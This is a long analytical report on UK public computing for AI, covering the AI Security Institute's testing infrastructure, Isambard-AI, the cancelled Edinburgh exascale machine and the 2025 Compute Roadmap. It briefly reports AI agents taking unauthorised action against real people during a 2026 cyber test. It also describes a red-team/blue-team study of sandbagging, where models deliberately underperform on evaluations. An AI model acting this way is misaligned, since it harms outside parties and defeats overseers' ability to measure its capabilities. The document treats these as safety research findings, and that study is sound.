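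AISI runs this loop with Inspect, a toolkit it made free to everyone in 2024. More than 240 people have contributed to it, AISI says, and other evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have built their own tests on it. Some of the work is routine maintenance. AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer* mentions fixing tests that break when a company changes its software.

For its part of these tests, AISI needs ordinary processors, storage and good security, but hardly any AI chips. Security has been the harder part. In 2026, during one of AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, which faster chips would not have helped to prevent. According to AISI's blog, the institute then changed the security of its test environments.

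Some tests need even less computing. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests, but also "expert probing", in which specialists work with a model by hand to see how much they can get it to do.

### Models that evaluators can run themselves

AISI can test an open-weight model by paying a commercial host to run it or by loading the weights onto chips it chooses. Paying a host is simpler, but if AISI runs the model, it can keep confidential test questions from other companies and ensure that the model doesn't change during testing.

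In a 2025 letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, the science secretary said he had instructed the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test models "open or closed". AISI has since tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and, with its American counterpart, Kimi K3. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. As the gap narrows, testing open models becomes more urgent, because a developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them.

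AISI has its own platform for hosting such models, and its engineers' guide, published in June 2026, includes a section on "supercomputer-scale inference" for the largest ones. Running twenty copies of a trillion-weight model at once, to get through a large set of tests quickly, would need about 480 of Isambard-AI's chips, or 9% of the machine. That is a lot for a university group but a modest share of a national facility. AISI would need the chips for only a few days at a time, and it could also rent that many.

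### Where AISI's work runs

AISI built its everyday research platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The institute's staff used AI models to attack a test copy of the platform. One model, using less than £150 of tokens, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. Engineers have since closed the route. In its job advertisements, AISI asks for experience with AWS or similar cloud services. For an engineer on the chemical and biological risks team, it also asks for experience with Slurm or similar software (AISI 2026). Slurm queues jobs on shared computers, including most supercomputers.

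AISI also uses Isambard-AI. The draft programme for the machine's user conference, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026), includes a talk by Jason Gwartz of AISI. In his abstract, Gwartz calls the machine "a critical part" of the institute's safety research since the earliest pilots, and lists uses from daily coding to large training and fine-tuning jobs. A speaker at a machine's user conference is unlikely to call it unimportant, but the uses he lists are specific and fit AISI's published training experiments. The University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026) says more generally that AISI uses Isambard-AI to understand the risks of advanced AI.

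Another AISI talk on the programme was about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that hides a dangerous ability this way could make an evaluation worthless. AISI's researchers set up a game in which a "red team" prepared the models and a "blue team" tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. They tried ten detection methods and concluded that current methods may not be reliable enough. Gwartz's abstract implies that this study used Isambard-AI. If so, it shows how a public computer can help with evaluation indirectly, by letting researchers develop better tests on models they control. But according to the sandbagging talk's abstract, the more effective methods need deep access to a model, which outside evaluators often lack.

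Evaluators would have little reason to use Isambard-AI to test closed models, because its expensive chips would sit idle until replies arrived from the company's data centre.

### More computing gives higher scores

AISI does not certify models as safe or decide whether companies can release them, so its influence depends on the accuracy of its measurements. Its founding paper raised the concern that evaluators might underestimate what models can do. In 2026 AISI found that stopping tests too soon is one cause of such underestimates.

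An agent working on a long task produces and rereads many tokens, and evaluators usually limit the number to control costs. Older models gained little from a higher limit because they soon got stuck, but newer ones keep making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

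The token limit has a large effect on AISI's headline measure, a model's estimated "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend in horizons for models released over the previous year is also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. With a limit below 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

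The gains depend on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much higher compute limits than usual on five public tests. The table shows the rise in average score, in percentage points, from the top of the usual compute range to the new limit.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
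|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the token limits were already generous. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, extra tokens don't help much, perhaps because the model has no way of checking its advice. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

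The scoring also makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Each model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. In half the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. Counting any right answer is less fair for medical diagnosis, because a patient isn't helped by an AI that gives the right diagnosis and then replaces it with a wrong one. It is fairer for cyber tasks, which worry AISI most here, because a hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked and can try again.

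### Who supplies the extra computing

The models in these experiments were closed, so they must have run on chips belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI or their cloud suppliers. Evaluators who want to run longer tests of closed models therefore need a bigger budget for tokens and a developer willing to let them use those extra tokens before release. If the developer sets a low limit, the evaluators may underestimate what the model can do, and they can't get around the limit by using spare chips in Bristol.

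Testing costs are manageable so far. AISI put the average cost of one attempt, limited to 50 million tokens, at about $10 and the maximum at under $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its set of short cyber tests would cost about $3,600 per model, compared with AISI's budget of £66 million a year. Even if all of the $3,600 went on chips, it would pay for only about 2,000 GPU-hours at Geodesic's valuation of $1.75 per GPU-hour, which is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for 23 minutes.

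Costs could rise quickly as models take on longer jobs. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At the highest price per token implied by the March figures, a billion-token attempt would cost about $1,200, and five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost about $430,000. AISI could still afford that for a few important models, but not for every model and every kind of risk. It is working on predicting the results of long tests from shorter ones, and has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

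When AISI hosts an open-weight model itself, it has to supply the chips. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million could multiply the chip time by up to twenty. AISI's finding is therefore a reason to give evaluators more public computing, but mainly for testing open-weight models.

### What "priority access" has meant in hours

In June 2026 AISI's website still advertised "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. That sum includes plans from 2023, most of which the next government cancelled, and it doesn't show how many computing hours the institute's researchers get.

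The UK government made a firmer promise in its July 2025 compute roadmap, which said it would "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. The accompanying ministerial statement also promised both bodies dedicated access. Unlike priority access, dedicated access should mean that part of the machine is set aside. But neither AISI nor the government appears to have published the size of that part, in GPU-hours or as a percentage.

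The best clue is the $500,000 worth of chip time that AISI gave Geodesic Research for the first quarter of 2026. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, that is roughly 286,000 GPU-hours, or about 130 chips running continuously for three months. Geodesic's appeal to donors doesn't name the machine, but it was probably Isambard-AI. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a later Geodesic paper, thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI and says the work would not have been possible without it.

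If so, AISI was able to give one small group about 2.4% of Isambard-AI's capacity over those three months, so its own share must have been at least that large. The promise of priority access has therefore been worth something, though its full value is unknown. The group used these hours for research on how training shapes a model's behaviour, not for testing companies' products before release.

### Computing for outside researchers

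AISI also funds research elsewhere. Its largest scheme for this, *The Alignment Project*, provides mainly money and commercial cloud computing. It offered grants of up to £1 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended, and by February 2026 the scheme and its partners had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was a partner when the scheme began in 2025 and offered grantees cloud credits. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so the worry about safety researchers renting computers from companies with a stake in AI applies here too.

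Public computing made up a much larger share of the support for Geodesic. AISI gave two of the group's researchers a grant of about $125,000 before they founded it, and the chip time that followed was worth four times as much. The researchers still needed help from the companies. For the 2026 paper, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied free credits for the models that wrote the artificial training text and marked the answers.

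## The 2024 cancellation and the Edinburgh supercomputer

In June 2026 AISI's website was still advertising £1.5 billion of compute, most of it for computers that nobody built. Labour won the July 2024 general election, and within about a month the new science secretary, Peter Kyle, had dropped £1.3 billion of his predecessors' plans. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* first reported the total, which was made up of £800 million for the exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. Only the £500 million was less than a year old, although the BBC described both sums that way. Jeremy Hunt had promised the exascale machine in March 2023, and ministers chose Edinburgh as the site that October.

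Kyle kept the £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn. DSIT explained in The Herald that this money was already in place and had gone out to the projects. Builders in Bristol had started work on the main Isambard-AI site two months earlier and continued.

### Whether the money existed

DSIT called the £1.3 billion an unfunded commitment. In the same week the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances.

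A British chancellor can announce funding long before it is in any department's budget. The Treasury normally sets departments' budgets in a spending review that covers several years. The latest full review at the time, in 2021, had set budgets only up to March 2025. Installation in Edinburgh was due to begin in 2025, so most of the £800 million would have been spent in years for which departments did not yet have budgets.

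According to Hansard's *Technology in Public Services* (2024), the Conservative MP David Reed asked Kyle in the Commons on 2 September why he had cut £1.3 billion. Kyle replied that he could not cut something that did not exist, because his predecessors had allocated no money to it. Two weeks later, his junior minister Feryal Clark said in a written answer that the exascale project had been in the 2023 Budget "but no new funding was allocated for it".

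Andrew Griffith, a science minister in the previous government who now shadowed Kyle, insisted that the machine was fully funded. UKRI would have paid for it out of a budget of nearly £9 billion a year, which the Conservatives planned to increase. Griffith said Kyle's predecessor had written to UKRI's chief executive that the project was a priority. Griffith had also told the BBC that, when the election was called, officials expected the department to underspend that year.

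The two men seem to have been talking about different letters. Griffith's went from DSIT to UKRI, while Kyle was complaining that none had come from the Treasury to DSIT. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records that Kyle said so explicitly in May 2025, when another Conservative, Alan Mak, repeated that the project was fully funded. Both could be right, because a minister can tell UKRI to prioritise something without giving it more money.

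UKRI could probably have afforded the machine, since £800 million over five years is less than 2% of its budget. But without new money it would have had to spend less on other research, and the increase Griffith was counting on depended on the Conservatives winning the election. The underspend is even weaker evidence that the money was available, because it applied to a single year and Griffith gave no figure for it.

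The Conservatives' own announcements also mostly support Kyle. Hunt had made the money subject to business case checks, and a week later Freeman could not tell an MP whose budget it would come from. When ministers picked Edinburgh seven months after that, UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* still described delivery as "subject to full business case approval". John Womersley, an adviser to the university who used to run one of the national research councils, said people in Edinburgh knew that the project "wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead (Times Higher Education, *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’*, 2024). None of this shows that the Treasury had allocated the money.

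Kyle went too far, though, in saying that the project didn't exist. The government had chosen a site, and Griffith said UKRI was already procuring equipment. Kyle also presented the cancellation as a matter of accounting, but it was a decision about priorities, since the lack of allocated money didn't force him to cancel. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had three choices (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024): take the money from the rest of his budget, keep talking about the project without admitting there was no money, or try to find more. The government found more money ten months later.

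The argument was almost entirely about Edinburgh. Griffith gave the supercomputer's cost as £1.3 billion, but that figure includes the £500 million for the AI Research Resource. In these exchanges neither he nor Mak argued separately for that £500 million, although it would have bought chips specifically for AI research.

### What Edinburgh had spent, and the reaction

It is doubtful that the University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, as news reports said, or that it had done so expecting the project to go ahead, as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) added. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, said in *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023) that the exascale machine would go into a new £31 million wing, built under a regional investment programme called the City Region Deal. But a history of the site in the centre's newsletter,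 EPCC (2026), dates the computer room built under that deal to December 2020, more than two years before Hunt promised the machine, and says it was built to support a regional data service. The two are almost certainly the same building, which would mean the university had offered the government a room it already had.

The room also had too little power for the whole machine. At Isambard-AI's efficiency, the room's 6 megawatts would run roughly a quarter of an exaflop at 64 bits, which is about what the Future of Compute panel wanted as a first stage. An exaflop would have required an extension like the one now being built.

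Much of the industry was angry. The BBC quoted the technology businessman Chris van der Kuyl calling the decision "idiotic". Another founder, Barney Hussey-Yeo, thought it would push more entrepreneurs to the United States. Sue Daley of techUK, who had sat on the Future of Compute panel, was more diplomatic and asked for new proposals quickly. In *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) wanted a long-term plan that would survive changes of government.

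Womersley compared the decision to Rishi Sunak's cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 railway, and took it as a sign that the Treasury was in charge. But he also gave one of the better arguments for spending the money differently. For every problem that needs an exascale machine, he said, ten need a machine a tenth as powerful and a hundred need one a hundredth as powerful, so a country shouldn't spend too much of its money on the biggest computer. The interviews by Davies and Vipra suggest the same is true for AI.

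The cancellation left Britain with neither the Edinburgh computer nor a place in the European Union's exascale project, which would have been difficult to join instead. Womersley said Britain had stayed out of the European project because a computer of its own would guarantee access to the whole machine, even if it was less advanced than the European one.

### What AISI lost

When Michelle Donelan announced the choice of Edinburgh in October 2023, she put AI safety first among the machine's uses, ahead of new drugs and clean energy. Sifted reported the plan as part of a push on AI safety. Ten months later, safety was almost absent from the debate over the cancellation. Griffith defended the machine for its value to AI, medicine, climate science and clean energy, and the university cited similar benefits. Kyle did not discuss how the cancellation would affect the government's own safety testers.

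Kyle was nonetheless interested in safety. Immediately after answering Reed in September, he promised binding regulations for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November he told the Lords committee that the planned law would require companies to submit models for testing before release, and would make the AI Safety Institute more independent. He called the institute a real success. He treated safety testing as a question of legal powers and access to models, which is reasonable for closed models but leaves out research that needs a lot of chips.

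The £1.5 billion that the institute had been advertising most likely combined four sums:

| Money announced | Amount | After August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource, March 2023 | £100 million | kept |
| Exascale machine, March 2023 | £800 million | cancelled |
| AI Research Resource, added at Bletchley | £200 million | kept |
| AI Research Resource, added in the Autumn Statement | £500 million | cancelled |
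| Total | £1.6 billion | £300 million kept |

The cancellation removed 81% of the planned money, based on the Treasury's unrounded total. Subtracting the cancelled £1.3 billion from the rounded total of £1.5 billion gives £200 million, which understates the remainder because the Treasury had rounded down.

That percentage overstates the institute's loss, because its priority access never covered the exascale machine. A fairer comparison is with the £800 million planned for the AI Research Resource alone, of which the government cancelled £500 million. At Isambard-AI's cost per chip, £500 million would have bought about 12,000 more chips, over twice as many as that machine has. The real number would have been lower, because newer chips cost more and some of the money might have gone on running costs.

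The institute lost nothing it was using at the time. The chips already running in Bristol and Cambridge stayed, and the extra machines could hardly have opened before 2025. The later effect is harder to judge. Isambard-AI has been big enough for Geodesic's experiments, so more chips would have mattered most to researchers who wanted to train larger models.

### From an exascale machine to a "national supercomputer"

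Kyle told the Lords that whatever he proposed next would be fully costed and funded, with the Treasury's agreement. Scientists waited seven months for the proposal. On 29 May 2025, Mark Parsons, the director of EPCC, still had no news of the exascale project except that the government was now using a different name for it, according to his slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2025). He pointed out that Germany was about to have an exascale machine and that Finland, whose economy is one-eleventh the size of Britain's, had just secured €612 million for a new project. Two weeks earlier, Labour and the Conservatives were still fighting over whether the original money had been real, as Villegas (2025) reported in *Funding for Edinburgh’s supercomputer ‘never existed’, says technology secretary*.

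Reeves revived the Edinburgh supercomputer project on 11 June, allocating it up to £750 million in her spending review. The 2023 promise had never been part of a spending review settlement. The new money was separate from the £1 billion that the government had promised for the AI Research Resource a few days before.

The new plan is less specific about what the money will buy. The 2023 machine was supposed to be exascale and 50 times as fast as any computer in the country. In *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, the UK government promised only the UK's most powerful supercomputer, and said its size would depend on value for money and users' needs. Ministers expected it to help with personalised medicine, greener air travel and climate modelling, but did not mention AI safety, which had been first on Donelan's list for the same site.

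The machine may still be exascale. EPCC is expanding its computer room's power capacity from 6 to 30 megawatts, with 24 available for the supercomputer. At Isambard-AI's efficiency, 24 megawatts would support about one exaflop at 64-bit precision, and newer chips should be more efficient. Suppliers' bids will determine whether £750 million can buy enough of them.

In July 2025 the government made Edinburgh the first National Supercomputing Centre, a title that the University of Edinburgh's *University named UK’s first National Supercomputing Centre* linked to the new machine. Work on the site started almost a year later. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) announced the start of construction on 25 June 2026 and gave autumn 2027 as the expected completion date for the site. UKRI, which will own the machine, opened the competition to supply it at the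 end of July 2026, more than thirteen months after Reeves announced the money.

By autumn 2026 the steel frame was up, and Parsons said the building was on schedule. He expects to know the winning supplier in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. Parsons chairs the group choosing the supplier, and EPCC has never before taken part in buying a national machine. He hopes EPCC's involvement will shorten the gap between installing the computer and letting researchers use it, which was a problem with Dawn. The full specification will depend on the winning bid, but the computer will be a large system built around GPUs.

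Under the 2023 plan, a supplier would have started installing the first part of the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2025, so the project is running two to three years late. The cancellation accounts for ten months of that, and the slow start to the procurement added more than a year. The original schedule might well have slipped too, as Isambard-AI's did. One consolation, according to Parsons, is that scientists have used the time to adapt many common programs to GPUs.

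Meanwhile, UKRI decided to close ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer in Edinburgh, in November 2026, over a year before its replacement opens. Parsons called this inexplicable. The closure will hardly affect AI researchers, because ARCHER2 has no AI chips. Scientists who run simulations on it will need another machine until 2028, and some may apply for time on Isambard-AI.

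## The 2025 plans for growth and a twentyfold expansion

In January 2025, five months after cancelling the £500 million expansion of the AI Research Resource, the Labour government agreed to a much larger one that would increase the resource's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. In July it committed over £1 billion to the plan. Ministers argued for the expansion mostly on the grounds of economic growth.

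### Clifford's plan

Soon after he became science secretary, Peter Kyle commissioned a national AI strategy from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit for the previous government. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains Clifford's fifty recommendations, the first six of which concern computing and data centres.

Clifford wanted the state to own or control some computers so that it could support research on national priorities, let academics and start-ups train models, and keep critical services running if the market ran short of chips. He expected these computers to be the smallest part of the country's computing.

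Clifford's second recommendation was to expand the AI Research Resource "by at least 20x by 2030", starting within six months, so that British researchers could train several AI models a year. He didn't show how he arrived at twenty. He assumed in a footnote that computing needs will keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion covers a little over two years of growth, and keeping up for five years would take a thousandfold expansion. Clifford wrote that Britain needed to "run to stand still", but if his assumption holds, the expanded resource would meet about a fiftieth of the share of computing needs that it met in 2025.

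He also wanted the government to steer machine time towards national priorities, arguing that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact". It would appoint programme directors who could quickly give large amounts of time to promising projects, much as managers do at DARPA, the American defence research agency.

In its response, the UK government accepted the twentyfold target. It also promised to start work on a new supercomputing facility that would double the resource's capacity, and to settle the site and suppliers in 2025.

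### The Compute Roadmap

In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July, Kyle's department promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, including over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource and up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer. Officials planned to spend about £250 million on the AI Research Resource in the first phase and about £750 million from 2027, with annual spending reaching over £300 million in 2029.

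The department planned to buy both supercomputers and cloud computing, and to let private companies build and perhaps run some of the machines. It would keep the capacity in Britain, use several suppliers and reserve part of the resource for new kinds of chip.

Ministers largely followed Clifford on who should get computing time, though the programme directors are not in the Roadmap. Officials complained that operators had focused on keeping machines full rather than on results, and said they would now prefer "big bets over small wins". There would be one track for general users, another for science in priority fields, and dedicated tracks for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit.

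Whether big bets are wise depends on the research. Most of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed thought researchers mainly needed small clusters. In a report for the government that Salmon described in November 2026, the consultancy Technopolis also expected future demand to be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains". But a single training run in Geodesic's study of AI stories took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and a researcher with a tenth of that could not have done the experiment. Clifford's advice is sound for safety research that trains models from scratch, as long as safety counts as a priority.

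### AI safety in the new plans

Clifford listed the AI Safety Institute among Britain's strengths. He wanted the government to keep expanding the institute's research, recruit leading scientists for it and increase its grants for outside safety work. He also argued that having its own leading AI companies would give Britain some influence over the safety of future AI. But he did not mention AI safety or the institute in any of his six recommendations on computing, and he did not mention computers when he recommended expanding the institute's research.

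The Roadmap named AI safety, climate science and the life sciences as fields where breakthroughs rarely come from one country alone. It promised AISI "dedicated compute access" for evaluating models, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and analysing the risks of the most advanced AI. AISI would decide how to use its computing time.

The Roadmap's examples of priority science are engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology, but not AI safety. University researchers who want to study AI safety therefore have to compete with general users or persuade AISI to share its time, as Geodesic did.

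In November 2023 Michelle Donelan put safety ahead of every other use of the computers. When the Roadmap came out, the UK government said it would make Britain "an AI maker rather than an AI taker", speed up growth and transform public services. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry supplied by a British contact, connects the programme with the government's "broader growth agenda" and does not mention safety. By June 2026 ministers were also stressing independence from foreign suppliers, and Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) described the aim as supporting British start-ups.

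On paper, though, the 2025 plans were better for AISI than the Bletchley announcement, because dedicated access is a firmer promise than the "priority access" Donelan had offered.

### Twenty Isambards, or a good deal less

The official target is to go from 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The 2025 figure is the speed of Isambard-AI alone, measured with 8-bit numbers and with sparsity, which means that it includes multiplications the chip skips. The target is therefore equivalent to twenty Isambard-AIs, or about 109,000 of the same chips.

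Newer chips are faster, so the government will need far fewer of them. The UK government (2025) estimated in the Roadmap's evidence annex that AI chips improve by 31% a year. The table applies that rate from 2022, when Nvidia introduced the H100. It also includes the AMD chip that Cambridge has since bought, for comparison. The comparison uses the two makers' ratings for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | Speed compared with an H100 | Chips needed for the target |
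|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as in Isambard-AI | 2022 | 1 | 109,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2.5 | 44,000 |
| Chip on the 31% trend | 2028 | 5 | 22,000 |
| Chip on the 31% trend | 2030 | 8.7 | 13,000 |

The AMD chip is slightly ahead of the trend, which makes the later rows more believable. Officials could also make the target easier to reach by rating the machine at a lower precision, since they did not specify one for an AI exaflop. Many new chips are about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Rating them at 4 bits would roughly halve the number of chips needed to reach 420 AI exaflops, but it would not make them train models twice as fast.

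Twenty copies of Isambard-AI at £225 million each would cost £4.5 billion. Clifford assumed that a pound spent on chips in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing as in 2025, which would reduce the cost to about £560 million. A budget of over £1 billion should then be enough, even if some purchases are made earlier at worse prices, though it may also have to cover electricity and staff. The OECD entry puts the government's commitment to Isambard-AI and Dawn at over £350 million by 2030, compared with the £300 million announced at Bletchley.

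A single machine with 420 AI exaflops could repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 training run in five to six days. It could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in just over four months, compared with more than seven years on Isambard-AI. Clifford's goal of several models a year would therefore be realistic in 2030 for models on the scale of 2025's best. However, the government is spreading the expansion over several sites, and splitting one training run between distant machines is slow and difficult.

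### What had been bought by December 2026

The only new computer to join the AI Research Resource by December 2026 was Zenith in Cambridge, which opened that June. It is probably a good deal smaller than Isambard-AI. The two would be roughly equal, and ministers would nearly have kept their promise to double the resource, if Zenith were six times as fast as Dawn at the same precision. But that would take about 2,000 chips, and Zenith's £36 million budget would have allowed only £18,000 for each, servers and network included, while Isambard-AI's chip packages cost about £25,000 each.

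Most of the expansion now depends on one machine that has not been built. In June 2026 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, promised £750 million for a "national AI supercomputer" to open in 2030. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, it will be part of the AI Research Resource. Edinburgh's supercomputer was allocated the same sum, but the University of Bristol lists the two as separate projects. The Roadmap had already set aside £750 million to expand the resource from 2027, so this may well be the same money, although ministers called it new.

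With Isambard-AI and Zenith in place, this machine would have to supply about nine-tenths of the 420 AI exaflops. That means building the equivalent of eighteen Isambard-AIs for the price of a little over three, so each pound would have to buy more than five times as much computing as it did for Isambard-AI. This is achievable if Clifford's assumption of an eightfold improvement holds. The schedule is a bigger worry, because 2030 is also the deadline for the target. Isambard-AI opened a year late, and a similar delay would leave the resource at a small fraction of its promised size at the deadline. Isambard-AI will also be near the end of its expected life by then.

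The kind of chip also affects what research the expansion can support. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) describes a mix of proven and next-generation processors, with £400 million for specialist chips. Bristol's account adds that £150 million of this is an advance commitment to buy new chips for inference, which ministers hope will help British designers. Chips built only to run finished models could be very useful to AISI for testing open-weight models, but they would not help anyone repeat Geodesic's training experiments. Users would also have to adapt their programs to unfamiliar hardware, as they did for Dawn.

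Olson reported in December 2026 that the University of Bristol's team was also seeking money to build a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI. It isn't clear whether the team is bidding for the £750 million computer or hoping for something else.

Cloud computing will contribute only a little to the target. UKRI has promised £250 million for it, but it is unclear how much of that has gone into contracts. At £2 per GPU-hour, the whole sum would rent about 125 million hours over four years, about two-thirds of what Isambard-AI could supply in that time.

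One of the largest promises of computing for British safety research comes from outside the public programme. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, which British cloud companies will provide, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). At the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Geodesic used in its paper, $50 million a year would buy nearly 29 million hours, or about 60% of Isambard-AI's maximum. At normal cloud prices it would buy fewer. The offer is generous and could well exceed what AISI gets from the public machines. But it also makes safety researchers dependent on a company that profits from faster AI development, and avoiding that kind of dependence was one of the reasons for having public computers.

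### Six pounds for every pound

In November 2026 the business department, BIST, published a report on the economic returns from Britain's public investments in AI computing. Its central estimate, according to Salmon, was a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending. The estimate is for AI computing in general, so it does not measure the return from Isambard-AI or Dawn.

Estimates for older machines have been higher. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 per £1, from benefits of more than £4.2 billion over five years. ARCHER2 had supported five years of research by then, whereas the full Isambard-AI had been open for sixteen months when the £6 estimate came out, so most of the benefits in that estimate must still have been forecasts.

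To produce a figure like this, an economist has to estimate the value of what the computers made possible and subtract the value of whatever would have happened anyway. The subtraction is the hardest part, because a start-up that gets free time on Isambard-AI might otherwise have rented chips and built the same product. In that case, the public has saved the company some money and gained little else. In London Economics' evaluation of the AI Research Resource, around two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. This is encouraging, but the users had an interest in keeping the service, and their answers don't show whether they could have done the same work without it.

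The government has already had to lower one of its estimates. Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, citing a study by the consultancy Public First. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an opposition MP that the study had been commissioned by Google, which sells AI. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government now expects £120 billion. In his written answer, published by UK Parliament, Narayan gave a range of £55 billion to £140 billion and called the estimates "hugely uncertain". The figures cover AI across the whole economy, so a 70% cut in them does not mean that the supercomputers will return 70% less. But the £400 billion figure was part of the case for investing.

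The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned about this kind of influence and recommended protecting public computing plans from industry lobbying. It also worried that private companies would capture much of the value of public investment.

Safety research is hard to value this way because its main benefit, if it works, is that some accidents don't happen. A programme that ministers judge by its return per pound will tend to favour drug discovery and start-ups over the safety research they promised at Bletchley.

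### How much computing Britain needs

Technopolis estimated that demand for AI computing is currently 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in hours on an H100, and will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly doubling every year. It also estimated that national facilities meet around 15% of Britain's current demand for advanced computing.

These two claims can't both describe the same demand. Fifteen per cent of 33 to 40 billion is 5 to 6 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year and Dawn about 9 million, from slower chips. To supply that much, the national facilities would have to be more than a hundred times as large as Isambard-AI. If the two machines' capacity were 15% of the total, the total would be only about 300 to 400 million hours.

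Technopolis was probably measuring different things. The 15% seems to come from a survey of people who use computing, and Technopolis acknowledged that users of national facilities were probably over-represented in it. The billions of hours must include companies running AI products for their customers. Isambard-AI's share of that total is only about 0.1%.

Even the larger total is hard to reconcile with other official figures. It would take about four million H100s running all year, which would draw around 4 gigawatts at Isambard-AI's power use per chip. In modelling for the evidence annex, McKinsey estimated British demand for AI computing at 1.8 gigawatts in 2024. Rapid growth since then, or work that British customers send to data centres abroad, could explain some of the difference. The forecast for 2031 is much harder to believe. It would need about 115 gigawatts with today's chips,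 or 29 gigawatts with chips that use a quarter of the power for the same work, while McKinsey's high estimate for 2035 was 13.6 gigawatts.

If the forecast of 1.1 trillion hours were right, the twentyfold expansion would still leave the public share of Britain's AI computing at around 0.1%, or about 950 million hours. That is a reason not to judge the AI Research Resource by its share of national demand, since a research facility is not expected to run the country's chatbots.

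Researchers' needs are a better guide, and they are often modest. The evidence annex describes RETFound, a model that diagnoses eye diseases from scans. Its developers had 8 to 16 A100 chips for a month, which was not enough, so they shrank their images from 1,000 pixels across to 128. The full images have 61 times as many pixels. If the computing needed rose in proportion, training on them would have taken at most 700,000 GPU-hours, less than a week on Isambard-AI. One machine of that size could solve many such problems, provided the researchers get access to it.

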